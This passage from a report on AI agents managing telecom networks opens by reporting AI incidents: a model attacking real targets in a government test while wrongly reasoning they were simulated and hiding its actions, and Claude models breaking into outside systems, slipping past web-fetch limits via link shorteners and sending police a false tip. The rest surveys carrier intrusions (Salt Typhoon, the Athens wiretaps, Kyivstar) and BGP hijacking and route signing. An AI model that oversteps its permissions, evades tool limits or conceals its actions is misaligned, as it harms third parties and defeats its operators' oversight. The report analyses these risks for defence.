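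It's also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026), in its account of the same work, reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour, though less of it, in models from other companies.

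These results make the "it thought it was a game" defence much less convincing. They also matter for carriers that might use software to check an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent, because an agent that has persuaded itself that its target is fake would show fewer of those signs.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. They detected the activity through general security monitoring, since there was no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

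The biggest difference from AISI's test is that a carrier's agent would not normally be told to hack anything. But the pressure to finish a blocked task could also arise in ordinary network operations. For example, an agent told to restore a link may find that the fault is in a router it is not allowed to change. The July test gives reason to ask whether the agent would report the problem or look for another way in, but it cannot show how often a network agent would do either.

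### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic found other cases when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In some cases the model tried to stop the task.

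The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful accident rate, because the vast majority of those transcripts showed no sign that Claude could reach an outside system.

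Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also notes that Claude did not try to hide its actions in these four cases, unlike Mythos 5 in AISI's test. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

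A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a milder group of cases, from both evaluations and its staff's use of Claude. They fall into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

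IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The company was assessing its own product, but it also chose to publish cases that outsiders might never have discovered.

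For a carrier, the link-shortening cases may be more informative than the false tip. In those cases, the model found an indirect route that the tool's limit did not cover. A network agent could do something similar if it lacked permission to change a router directly but could edit a template that another system later applies to that router. This could happen without a hostile goal or unusual skill if the carrier's software failed to block something the carrier meant to forbid.

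Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access during its internal evaluations. A carrier can similarly keep an agent off its live network while testing it on a copy, but not once the agent is in service, because an agent that repairs routers must reach them.

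## What past intruders did inside carrier networks

Intruders have taken control of carriers' systems several times without subverting a management AI. In the largest known case, the Salt Typhoon hackers stole information from more than a million Americans and probably captured the calls or texts of fewer than 100. In Greece, someone tapped the prime minister's phone using functions built into the carrier's exchanges. In Ukraine, hackers wiped many of the systems of the country's largest mobile carrier. These cases are better evidence of what access to a carrier is worth than any laboratory test. But the carriers have published little about them, and most of the facts come from officials, journalists and security companies, whose accounts sometimes conflict.

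### The carriers Salt Typhoon breached

Salt Typhoon is a security industry name for hackers whom the US government links to China's intelligence services. The Chinese government denies responsibility (Tucker, 2024, *Chinese spies infiltrated yet another U.S. telecom and accessed private conversations*). NSA and its partners avoid the name in their August 2025 advisory because the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what each security company tracks. These differences in scope may explain why published dates and victim counts differ.

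In late December 2024 Anne Neuberger, then the US deputy national security adviser, said the hackers had breached nine US telecom companies. The companies included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). In January 2025 the Wall Street Journal also named Charter, Consolidated and Windstream as victims, according to SANS's *NewsBites*. The White House had not named the ninth company, so some of these three may already have been in its count.

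Some press lists also include T-Mobile, which disputes this. Its security chief writes in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024) that someone tried to get in from the network of a wireline carrier connected to T-Mobile's. The company cut the connection and says the intruders never reached customers' calls, voicemails or texts. It could not tell whether they were Salt Typhoon. This is a company's account of its own defences, but it suggests that one compromised carrier can expose others connected to it.

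The FBI later counted more than 200 targeted organisations in the United States and activity in 80 countries. The figures cover government, transport, hotel and military networks as well as carriers.

### How they got in

The hackers mostly used weaknesses that the carriers could have fixed. NSA and its partners found that the hackers had considerable success with publicly known software flaws, and did not observe them using flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said much the same in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). But NSA and its partners also call the initial entry points a "critical information gap", so the public explanation may be incomplete.

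A central management plane is dangerous because one compromised account can give intruders access to many routers. At one carrier, the hackers took over a single administrator account that had access to more than 100,000 routers, Neuberger said in remarks that Cybersecurity Dive reported.

According to NSA and its partners, hackers also used the credentials of automation tools, such as programs that back up router settings, to find and log in to other devices. An AI that manages the network needs similar credentials, so these intrusions are a close precedent for stealing its credentials.

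An older weakness, in Signalling System 7 (SS7), seems to have mattered less than its publicity suggests. Carriers use this protocol to set up calls and to find phones roaming on other networks. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022, and then withheld for four years, warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecom networks, including SS7. Senator Ron Wyden says publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. However, two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for some early scouting, not to get in. Fixing SS7 alone would therefore probably not have stopped them, although broader security requirements might have.

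The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC cyber-espionage campaign penetrates US telecom infrastructure* reports a belief among investigators that the hackers used artificial intelligence as one of their methods, but gives no details of how they used it. The methods described in the official advisory require only ordinary tools and accounts.

### What they did to the routers

The advisory from the NSA and its partners combines findings from many investigations, so it lists what the hackers have done across networks rather than at any one carrier. It mainly covers the large backbone routers and the routers that connect carriers to their customers.

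The hackers first made sure they could get back in. They added their own addresses to the lists of those allowed to connect, enabled extra remote login methods and created new accounts. A carrier that fixed the original flaw could therefore still have intruders on its routers.

They then collected the logins of the carrier's staff, each of which could give them access to more routers. When an engineer logs in to a router, the router commonly checks the password with a central server. The hackers recorded this traffic, which was often poorly protected, and in some cases changed a router's settings so that it sent login attempts to a server they controlled. In the advisory's case study, recording logins was probably the main purpose of the intrusion.

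Intruders who controlled a router could copy the traffic that crossed it. They recorded traffic from particular customers of internet providers and changed routing tables to send some traffic to their own equipment. They also built tunnels (private paths that wrap one stream of traffic inside another) and took data out across the links between carriers. Manufacturers build most of these functions into routers for engineers to use, so an intruder with the right permissions could do much of this without installing unusual software.

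The hackers also deleted logs or stopped routers from sending them to the central collector. Neuberger said many companies had not been keeping adequate logs. Both problems limit how much a detection model could have helped, because it would have had fewer records to analyse.

The stolen material included subscriber records, passwords, network diagrams and lists of equipment and suppliers. Some of this has little intelligence value but would be very useful for planning another intrusion.

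### A million people's data and fewer than 100 people's calls

In November 2024, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a "limited number" of people, mainly in government or politics. The agencies also confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

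Call records are metadata and don't include the content of calls. CyberScoop (2025) reported that an FBI official called the collection of these records "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate". Machtinger said the hackers directly stole information from well over a million Americans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026).

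Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers obtained call audio and the content of texts from a much smaller group. Neuberger said they probably stole the communications of fewer than 100 people. By her estimate and Machtinger's, fewer than one in 10,000 of the people affected had the content of their calls or texts stolen. This ratio is rough, because the two estimates are more than a year apart and missing logs make both uncertain.

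The two kinds of theft seem to have been steps in one operation. Officials told reporters that the hackers wanted to work out who owned each phone and then listen in if the owner was a government target of interest. Many of the people affected were in the Washington and Virginia area. The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets* lists Donald Trump and JD Vance, then campaigning for office, among those whose phones the hackers reached.

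Reports differ on whether the hackers geolocated millions of people or were only able to. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they "geolocated millions of individuals at will". In Pakistan Today's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*, Neuberger said their access gave them the capability to geolocate millions of people and record calls at will. That statement is not evidence that they tracked millions of people.

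Machtinger expects the Chinese government to keep the data indefinitely and combine it with whatever else it steals, though he acknowledged that the FBI does not know what China intends to do with much of it. Call records can stay useful for years, since a junior official's contacts in 2023 may be of far more interest if that person is a minister in 2033.

### How long it lasted and whether it has ended

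Published start dates for the intrusions differ by several years. The FBI dates the telecom intrusions to at least 2019, and NSA and its partners date the wider activity to at least 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers entered the US carriers' networks by mid-2023, if not earlier, and kept access to one of them for about 18 months. The dates probably differ because the earlier ones cover the whole campaign and the later ones cover particular networks.

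The US investigation began in late spring 2024, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that the agency's staff had earlier spotted the same hackers on federal networks, which had helped investigators find servers the group was renting. The ninth carrier found the intrusion into its network only after the government told companies what to look for.

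AT&T and Verizon declared their networks secure in December 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC to Roll Back Network Protection*. In the same month, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hackers were still in every compromised network. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, later told CyberScoop that the hackers were "largely contained" and "dormant", remarks that The Verge Today's *Salt Typhoon telecom hackers are “not actively infiltrating information”* repeated, but dormant hackers may still have a way in.

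The dispute continued in 2026. AT&T and Verizon had hired the security company Mandiant to assess their networks, and Senator Maria Cantwell asked for the results. In a February letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, she wrote that the carriers had refused to hand them over and had apparently stopped Mandiant from doing so. She also cited reports that the hackers were probably still inside US networks. AT&T declined to comment, according to Broadband Breakfast. Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat and was fighting a Republican decision to withdraw security rules, so her letter is an argument rather than a neutral finding. The Mandiant assessments, which the carriers hold, are the obvious evidence that could settle the dispute.

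Machtinger said that month that the threat was "still very, very much ongoing". He was describing Salt Typhoon and Chinese intelligence in general, not confirming that hackers remained inside a particular carrier. Nextgov/FCW concluded that nobody had confirmed the hackers' complete removal.

The NSA and its partners warn that the intruders sometimes compromised mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. If a carrier closes one entry point at a time, the intruders may learn of the investigation and protect the rest. The agencies therefore advise finding as much of the intrusion as possible before removing it all at once. A carrier with poor logs would struggle to know when it had found everything.

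In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) raised another possible way for intruders to get back in, finding that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had a large presence in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* (2026) reports that China Mobile's international network appeared at least 192 times in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. The committee acknowledged that this evidence was not definitive and did not accuse China Mobile's US staff of taking part. Large carriers pass on traffic for people they know nothing about, so the routes alone are weak evidence of involvement.

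### When someone turns the wiretaps around

Lawful intercept systems attract intruders because they can copy a chosen person's communications and because their records show whom the authorities are watching. Intruders have exploited both the copying function and the records.

The clearest example of the first is the wiretapping of Vodafone Greece in 2004 and 2005, which Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's Ericsson exchanges contained functions for tapping calls, but Vodafone had not installed the separate system that staff would have used to authorise taps and log them. Shortly before the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders secretly added software to four exchanges to use the tapping functions directly. Whenever a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of a group of prepaid mobile phones.

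The intruders tapped more than 100 phones, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. In January 2005 they made a mistake while updating their software, and some text messages stopped arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the unauthorized software in early March.

Vodafone removed the software within days, before investigators could use it to trace the people listening. The public did not learn of the taps until February 2006. In 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens, but responsibility remains unproven.

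The intruders in the Greek network controlled only four exchanges, compared with Salt Typhoon's thousands of routers, yet they could listen to a country's leaders. The number of devices an intruder controls is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

In the Salt Typhoon case, the evidence that hackers used the intercept systems to tap people is less clear. The FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers stole information connected to court orders. Nextgov/FCW reports that access to the intercept systems also allowed them to target the calls of Trump and Vance. That may be right, but the agencies did not explain in their statement how the hackers captured anyone's calls, and the hackers had other ways to copy traffic.

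Even a list of phone numbers from such a system can be valuable, because a foreign intelligence service that finds one of its agents' numbers on the list can warn the agent or cut contact. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in one of its surveillance systems, which held metadata on the communications of people under investigation. The intruders had got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026).

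This system belonged to the FBI, not a carrier, so intercept results could be stolen from it even if the carrier had followed every rule for its own intercept equipment. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident", and Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) adds that the affected system held personal information about the subjects of investigations. The Wall Street Journal reported suspected links to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm.

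### Implants in the mobile core

The security company Rapid7 reports in *BPFdoor in Telecom Networks* (2026) that a group with links to China, which it calls Red Menshen, has hidden malicious software in telecom networks for long-term espionage. The main implant, BPFdoor, sits deep in a server's operating system and does nothing visible until its operator sends it a particular signal. It then gives the operator remote control of the server.

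Much of a mobile core runs on servers like these. Some versions of BPFdoor can inspect signalling, the messages that carriers' systems exchange to identify phones, set up calls and track each phone's location. According to Rapid7, access to signalling in older or badly secured networks can expose the content of texts, permanent subscriber identifiers and the location of phones. An intruder with this access could track a person's location without breaking into a backbone router.

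Rapid7's strongest evidence comes from the software. Its researchers grouped many BPFdoor samples by similarities in their code and studied the outliers, which led them to a previously undocumented version. Some samples imitate maintenance software for a type of server common in telecom networks, and other tools from the same intrusions try usernames specific to subscriber systems. These details make it likely that the developers had carriers in mind.

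The evidence is weaker on what the hackers have done with this access. Rapid7 describes what signalling could reveal, but a capability in malware does not prove that anyone has used it on subscribers. The company was still identifying potential victims when it published. It also sells detection services, so it has a reason to describe the threat vividly, and phrases like "population-level visibility" go beyond what code samples can establish. Attribution is also uncertain in any one case, because BPFdoor's source code reportedly leaked in 2022 and other groups could have used it.

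BPFdoor has been confirmed at at least one named carrier, SK Telecom. South Korean government investigators found it on the company's servers in 2025, after a theft of SIM card data that affected about 27 million subscriber identifiers. The earliest infection dated from 2021, which supports Rapid7's view that such implants can stay in a carrier for years.

### The destruction of Kyivstar's systems

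On 12 December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile carrier, with about 24 million subscribers, and phones lost service across the country. The outage also disrupted some bank machines, card payments and air-raid warning systems. Kyivstar took about eight days to restore its main services.

Most of what is publicly known about the intrusion comes from Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, who spoke to Reuters in January 2024. Vitiuk said the hackers had been inside since at least May 2023, probably with full access since November. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers, which he said completely destroyed the carrier's core. He blamed Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence.

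Vitiuk also thought the hackers' access would have let them locate phones, read text messages and steal personal data. Kyivstar said it had found no leak of subscribers' data. They disagreed partly because Vitiuk was describing what the hackers could have done, while Kyivstar was describing what it had found. By wiping the systems, the hackers may also have destroyed evidence that would have shown whether they had spied on anyone first.

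Kyivstar helps in judging the other cases because its attackers seem to have had much the same choice as Salt Typhoon, to spy on the network or disable it. Access deep enough to copy traffic or read subscriber records is often deep enough to delete the systems that provide the service. What intruders do with that access depends largely on what they want. A spy usually needs the network to keep working, but a country at war may decide an outage is worth more than the information.

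The attack also shows that the harm from destroying a carrier's systems can be limited. Ukraine had other carriers, and many people bought a second SIM card to use them. Vitiuk said the effect on the military was small because it relied on other means of communication. The theft of call records can't be undone, but Kyivstar's engineers rebuilt most of the service in just over a week.

### Time inside and means of discovery

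| Case | Access | Known scale | Time inside | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece | Four exchanges and their tapping functions | More than 100 phones | About 7 months | The intruders' faulty update stopped some texts |
| Salt Typhoon | Routers, call records and some court-order data | At least 9 US carriers; data from over a million people; calls or texts of probably under 100 | About 18 months at one carrier; several years overall | Government investigations, then guidance to carriers |
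| Implants that Rapid7 reported | Servers in telecom networks | Rapid7 was still identifying victims in March 2026 | Long-term by design | Researchers compared malware samples |
| Kyivstar | Much of the core | About 24 million subscribers without service | At least 7 months | The hackers destroyed the systems |

The carriers in Greece and Ukraine discovered the intruders because they caused damage, accidentally in Greece and deliberately in Ukraine. Neither carrier seems to have found them by noticing a suspicious login or command. The Greek intrusion could have lasted longer if the intruders had tested their update better, and the Kyivstar intrusion could have lasted longer if the hackers had chosen to keep listening. Intrusions in general may last longer than the known cases suggest, because the most careful intruders are the least likely to appear in the table.

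T-Mobile's account is an exception, since the company says it detected the attempt itself and stopped it before the intruders reached sensitive customer data. If the ninth Salt Typhoon victim could find the hackers once it had a description of their methods, at least some traces had survived, and better monitoring might have picked up those traces sooner.

### What encryption leaves an interceptor

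Encryption would have protected some of Salt Typhoon's victims much better than others, because what an interceptor can read depends on where the encryption begins and ends. An ordinary call is normally encrypted between the phone and the base station, but the carrier decrypts it to handle the call. The carrier cannot decrypt a call that is encrypted end to end.

| Communication | Can someone inside the carrier usually get the content? | What else the carrier's systems reveal |
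|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone call | Yes | Both numbers, time, length and the phone's approximate location |
| Ordinary text message | Yes | Both numbers, time and approximate location |
| End-to-end encrypted message or call | No | Addresses contacted, time, amount of data and approximate location |
| Encrypted web page | No | The site's address and often its name, time, amount of data and approximate location |

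US agencies responded to the hacks by urging people to use encrypted messaging apps. This was good advice for the small group whose calls and texts the hackers captured. It would have done much less for the million or more people whose call records they stole, because a carrier needs to know which numbers are calling each other to connect and bill an ordinary call. Using an app instead keeps the other person's number out of the carrier's records, but the app company may hold similar ones.

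No app can hide a connected phone's approximate location from the mobile network, because the network has to keep track of which base station can reach the phone. Someone with a few weeks of this data could guess that a phone located at one address at night and at a ministry on weekdays belongs to an official who lives at that address. If another phone is regularly with it in the evening, the interceptor also learns something about the official's private life without reading any messages.

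An intruder who can read ordinary texts may also be able to take over accounts on encrypted services, because many services send login codes by text. Vitiuk thought the hackers who broke into Kyivstar might have been able to steal accounts on the messaging app Telegram. An extra password or a login method that doesn't depend on texts reduces the risk.

Carriers also need to encrypt their own staff's logins. Salt Typhoon's hackers could recover working passwords from recorded traffic because some routers sent login details with weak protection or none. Even when a customer's message is secure, anyone with the password to the router carrying it can copy the metadata or switch the router off.

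## Routing changes that diverted or cut off traffic

A network can draw in another network's traffic by announcing a false route, without breaking into that network. These diversions have lasted from a few minutes to more than a day, and one in August 2026 let an attacker deliver malicious software under a valid website certificate. The largest outages involved no attacker. Facebook, Rogers and Optus cut off millions of people through faulty changes or unsafe settings. An AI with write access to backbone routers could make many of the same changes, so these events help show the damage it could do.

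### How a false route wins

Nobody runs the internet's routing as a whole. *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, explains that a network needs no permission to join and does not have to prove it is competent. It finds a neighbour willing to exchange routes, usually for a fee, and its announcements then spread from network to network. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a study of routing security software, notes that BGP messages carry no proof that they are genuine. A router can therefore check them only against the filters and outside records that its owner has chosen to use.

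Suppose a bank holds the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, a range reserved for examples, and hosts its website at 203.0.113.10. It announces the addresses as one block, 203.0.113.0/24. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so a larger number means a smaller block. If a hostile network announces the same block, every other network chooses between the two routes using its usual preferences. Networks close to the attacker will probably pick the false route, while those close to the bank keep the genuine one.

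If the attacker instead announces 203.0.113.0/25, the lower half of the block, routers prefer that route regardless of distance because it covers a smaller block. The bank loses its website's traffic from every network that accepts the false route, though traffic to 203.0.113.200, in the upper half, still arrives. Most networks reject blocks this small, so a real attacker would usually announce a block of 256 addresses from within a larger one.

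Interception is harder than diversion because the attacker must still get the traffic to the bank. If the attacker forwards the packets to a neighbouring network that uses the false route, that network sends them straight back. The attacker therefore needs a path through networks that don't use the false route, or a tunnel to one of them, and enough capacity to carry all the diverted traffic in and out. Even then, the bank's replies usually take their normal route to the customer, so the attacker sees only the traffic sent to the bank.

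An attacker can avoid these problems by posing as the destination. In November 2026, false routes diverted bitcoin-mining machines from the pool that coordinated their work to an impostor. Thompson (2026), in *BGP Attack Diverted 1.9 EH/s of Bitcoin Mining Power*, puts the diverted computing power at up to 1.9 billion billion guesses a second. The machines used an old protocol that did not authenticate the pool. Web browsers check the identity of the sites they connect to, so an attacker impersonating a website also needs a certificate that the browser accepts for that site.

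### Three diversions, from 2010 to 2026

On 8 April 2010, China Telecom announced routes to tens of thousands of address blocks belonging to other networks, and withdrew them about 18 minutes later. Silicon UK's *Experts Say China Web Traffic Hijack Was ‘Overhyped’* (2010) reports about 37,000 networks, while *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies* (Gill, 2012) counts 50,000 blocks. China Telecom normally announced about 40, according to eWEEK.

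The event got little attention until that November, when a US congressional commission reported that servers in China had received all traffic to "about 15 percent of the Internet's destinations". Dark Reading's *For 18 minutes, world's Internet traffic was in China's hands* (2010) quotes researchers at the security company McAfee as saying that a significant portion of the world's traffic had passed through China.

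But China Telecom had announced 15 per cent of the world's routes, and a far smaller share of traffic followed them. In *FUD*, a post to an operators' mailing list, a network engineer guessed that 1 to 2 per cent of traffic was diverted. A researcher cited by Softpedia (2010) put the share at about 0.015 per cent. Craig Labovitz of Arbor Networks, which measured internet traffic, told eWEEK that the false routes had not spread. Even the highest of these estimates is less than a seventh of the commission's figure.

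*Chinese BGP incident* (2010), an engineer's analysis, explains that the diversion was small because most networks already had better paths and ignored the new ones. Very few of the false routes covered smaller blocks of addresses than other networks' genuine routes, so most could attract traffic only where they offered a shorter path. Someone trying to capture the most traffic would probably have announced smaller blocks.

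It is still unclear whether anyone in China meant to intercept traffic. The full paper *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies* recounts an early analysis by the monitoring group BGPmon, which found that most of the affected blocks belonged to organisations in the United States and China. This matched the geographic spread of address blocks in general, so it does not suggest targeting. Gill explains that interception was possible because China Telecom had enough capacity to carry the extra traffic and different parts of its network could hold different routes, which let traffic flow in and back out to its destination. A few packets did take this detour, but there is no public evidence that anyone recorded them, and China Telecom would probably have seen only one direction of each conversation.

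The evidence of diversion is stronger for 6 June 2019. Safe Host, a Swiss data-centre company, leaked more than 70,000 routes to China Telecom in Frankfurt, perhaps a tenth of all the routes then in use. China Telecom passed them on to the rest of the internet. Internet Society's *Large European Routing Leak Sends Traffic Through China Telecom* (2019) lists Swisscom, KPN, Bouygues Telecom and Numericable-SFR among the worst-affected networks, and reports that many of the leaked routes lasted over two hours. APNIC's *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019) includes test packets that travelled through China Telecom's network on their way from Virginia to Vienna and from Toronto to France. These tests confirm that traffic took the detour, but they don't measure how much.

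Many of the leaked routes covered smaller address blocks than the genuine ones, which suggests that they came from a route optimiser, software that splits blocks into pieces so that a network can steer its outgoing traffic more precisely. The pieces are harmless inside the network, but if they leak, they override the genuine routes wherever other networks accept them, so an optimiser can contribute to a serious diversion even when it works as designed.

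The August 2026 hijack was much smaller and clearly malicious. Someone took over the routes to 256 addresses used by Softaculous, whose Virtualizor program manages virtual servers. The addresses belonged to a block of 65,536 that the German hosting company Hetzner normally announced. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, traces the false route to the hosting provider NexonHost and thinks an intruder or a customer exploited weaknesses in its security.

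*Security Incident* (alons, 2026), Softaculous's own account, measures the spread of the false route using 368 networks that report their routes to Europe's address registry. While the route was active, about 72 per cent of these networks would have sent traffic for the affected addresses to the attacker. The route kept appearing and disappearing, with one gap of about 11 hours, so the average over the 33 hours was 28 per cent. The company stresses that these figures count routes, not data. It confirmed that a malicious update had reached a handful of servers, but it cannot list them all because the update came from the attacker's machine and left no record in the company's logs.

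### Why routes are a poor measure of traffic

False routes for 256 addresses in 2026 did more demonstrable harm than false routes for 50,000 address blocks in 2010. A count of routes treats a busy data centre the same as a block that hardly anyone uses. When signed records covered half of the world's routes, the routing engineer Job Snijders announced that an estimated 70 per cent of traffic was going to destinations covered by those records. The count also leaves out how many other networks accepted a false route and how much traffic they were sending to the destination, so it usually overstates how much traffic the attacker captured.

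Route counts can miss a disruption too. After an undersea cable failed off Pakistan on 18 November 2026, web traffic in the country fell by as much as 36 per cent. BGPKIT's *What BGP shows during the 2026-11-18 SMW5 cable fault* (2026) found that the number of reachable address blocks barely changed. Carriers had rerouted traffic over other cables, so the addresses remained reachable, but many users had slower or less reliable connections.

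Intent is even harder to infer from routing data. LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents* notes that "hijack" usually implies malice and "leak" an accident, but the two can look alike from outside. On 2 January 2026, a Venezuelan network leaked routes several times within about two hours, which raised suspicions of interception. Cloudflare's *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt this. The network had listed itself several times in the path, which made the route less attractive to others, and it was already a provider for the network whose traffic it would have been trying to capture. These are good reasons to think a competent attacker was not responsible, but they don't rule out an incompetent one.

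### What signed records stop

A signed route record, formally a Route Origin Authorization, lets the holder of an address block name the network that may announce it. The record can also set the smallest piece of the block that the network may announce separately. Other networks download these records, verify their signatures and check each BGP announcement against them. An announcement that conflicts with a record is invalid, and a network that enforces the check drops it. If no record covers a block, the check cannot reject any announcement of it.

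In the earlier example, the bank would publish a record that names its own network as the origin of 203.0.113.0/24 and allows no smaller pieces. The attacker's /25 would fail because it is too small. Unless the attacker forged the origin, it would also fail because its origin would be wrong.

By 26 July 2026 signed records covered 65.58 per cent of IPv4 blocks and 73.52 per cent of blocks in the newer IPv6 system, according to Hurricane Electric figures in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). NIST's monitor gave similar results, between 56.5 and 65.5 per cent over the four quarters to spring 2026 (Gorman, *Routing Security Update*, 2026). China accounts for some of the recent growth. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that coverage there rose from 4 to 81 per cent after the national registry began publishing records for the largest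 providers.

Fewer networks check the records than publish them. Ipregistry cites research in which 12.3 per cent of networks had full protection and 36.2 per cent did not check at all. Checking also protects other networks, because a large carrier that drops a false route keeps it from spreading. Kentik says better practices now often confine leaks to the country or region where they start. It was describing an exception, in which a company that protects networks from traffic floods leaked routes and misdirected traffic from around the world through Bucharest.

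A mistake in a signed record can cause an outage too. When North Korea was introducing a record for its four address blocks, an error cut the whole country off from the internet. Anyone who controls a carrier's account at the address registry can therefore disrupt the carrier's traffic without access to its routers.

### What the records miss

The biggest weakness of signed records is that they verify only the network at the end of the path, so an attacker can forge a path that ends with the right network. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) uses public archives to reconstruct a 2026 campaign against Chinese carriers that used both approaches.

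From 10 June to 7 July, two networks announced themselves as the origin of 13 blocks of 256 addresses belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. None of the blocks had a signed record at the time. The announcements came in bursts with a median length of 5.5 minutes. By November, 12 of the 13 blocks had records that would have made the false routes invalid.

The attackers changed their method on 19 July. They began leaving the genuine carrier at the end of each path and inserting one of their own networks as its apparent provider. Networks checking signed records would have found no reason to reject these routes. The first day's announcements covered about 1.44 million addresses, and a single snapshot on 1 August contained 1,294 China Mobile address blocks. The forged paths disappeared after 14 October.

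At first, BGPKIT searched only for false origins and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. It found the other phase when it searched for the attackers' networks anywhere in a route's path. A carrier that monitors only the origins of its routes could make the same mistake. The archives do not show how much traffic the attackers received or what they wanted it for.

Hetzner had a signed record in August 2026, but it allowed announcements of any piece of the block down to 256 addresses, although Hetzner announced only the whole block. The attacker announced a piece of the permitted size and forged a path ending in Hetzner's network, so the false route passed the check. Every network that accepted the false route used it, because there was no genuine route for the smaller block.

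Madory argues that a signed record authorising only the whole block would have greatly reduced the spread. The attacker would then have had to announce all 65,536 addresses, and its longer path would have put it at a disadvantage against Hetzner. Bryton Herdes, a network engineer at Cloudflare, made the same point on a European routing mailing list. In the same discussion, Bensley (*RTBH and RPKI*, 2026) asked why the larger carrier that connected NexonHost to the internet had accepted the block at all. Signed records do not replace a carrier's older duty to check what a customer is entitled to announce.

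They also can't help if the carrier doesn't know who the customer is. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes someone who used forged identity documents to pose as the holder of a network number. A multinational provider failed to verify the company and connected it, so the impostor could announce routes in short bursts.

### Checking the rest of the path

A newer kind of record would let networks catch many forged paths. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, which others use to check whether the steps in a path are plausible. Cloudflare's *ASPA* (short for Autonomous System Provider Authorization) explains that these records are mainly meant to stop route leaks. If Hetzner had published such a list without NexonHost on it, networks that checked the list could have rejected the false route in August.

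Few networks publish these lists yet. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found them for about 0.5 per cent of networks at the start of 2026, and Hurricane Electric counted 2.54 per cent in July. Three of the five regional address registries supported the lists by July, and APNIC (2026) expected the others to follow by the end of the year. But APNIC also reports that few networks have begun checking paths against the lists, so most of the benefit is still to come.

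A stricter system, BGPsec, would have every network on a path sign the announcement. It requires routers to do much more work, and Noction's *ASPA RPKI cryptographic upgrade for BGP path security* describes its deployment as near zero. None of these systems checks whether an announcement made by a carrier's own software was intended. An intruder who controls a legitimate network could still announce that network's addresses incorrectly or withdraw them.

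### How a diverted route wins a website certificate

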